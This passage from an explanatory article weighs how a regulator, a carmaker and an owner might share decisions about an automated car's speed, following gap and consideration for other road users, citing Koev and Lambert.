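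The argument for regulation is that people outside the car bear part of the risk but choose neither the owner's settings nor the maker's defaults. A common rule also protects a careful manufacturer from losing customers to one that offers faster driving. Koev suggests a city could require a minimum level of consideration from automated cars in its centre. Inspectors could then compare the setting a manufacturer declares with how the car behaves.

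Regulation is also difficult, because good driving differs between countries, as the Dutch and American answers about the empty motorway showed. A simple rule can also be wrong for a particular road. Lambert says nobody wants a car that does exactly 50 when the traffic around it is doing 60. Requiring automated cars to be considerate could also backfire if other drivers learn that these cars always give way and start pushing in front of them.

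The strongest arguments support giving the regulator, the maker and the owner different decisions. The regulator has the best claim to limit how much danger a car may impose on others. Within those limits, the maker is best placed to judge what the car can do safely in each situation, and the owner should choose among the safe options. Many disputes would also be easier to settle if cars treated requests for more caution differently from requests for less. Lambert wanted to slow the car down, and a control that could only lower Tesla's chosen speed would have let him, usually with only a small delay to others. Similarly, a car that remembers its owner's takeovers could keep a longer gap after the owner has asked for one a few times, but never go below the minimum gap, however often the owner takes over to tailgate.
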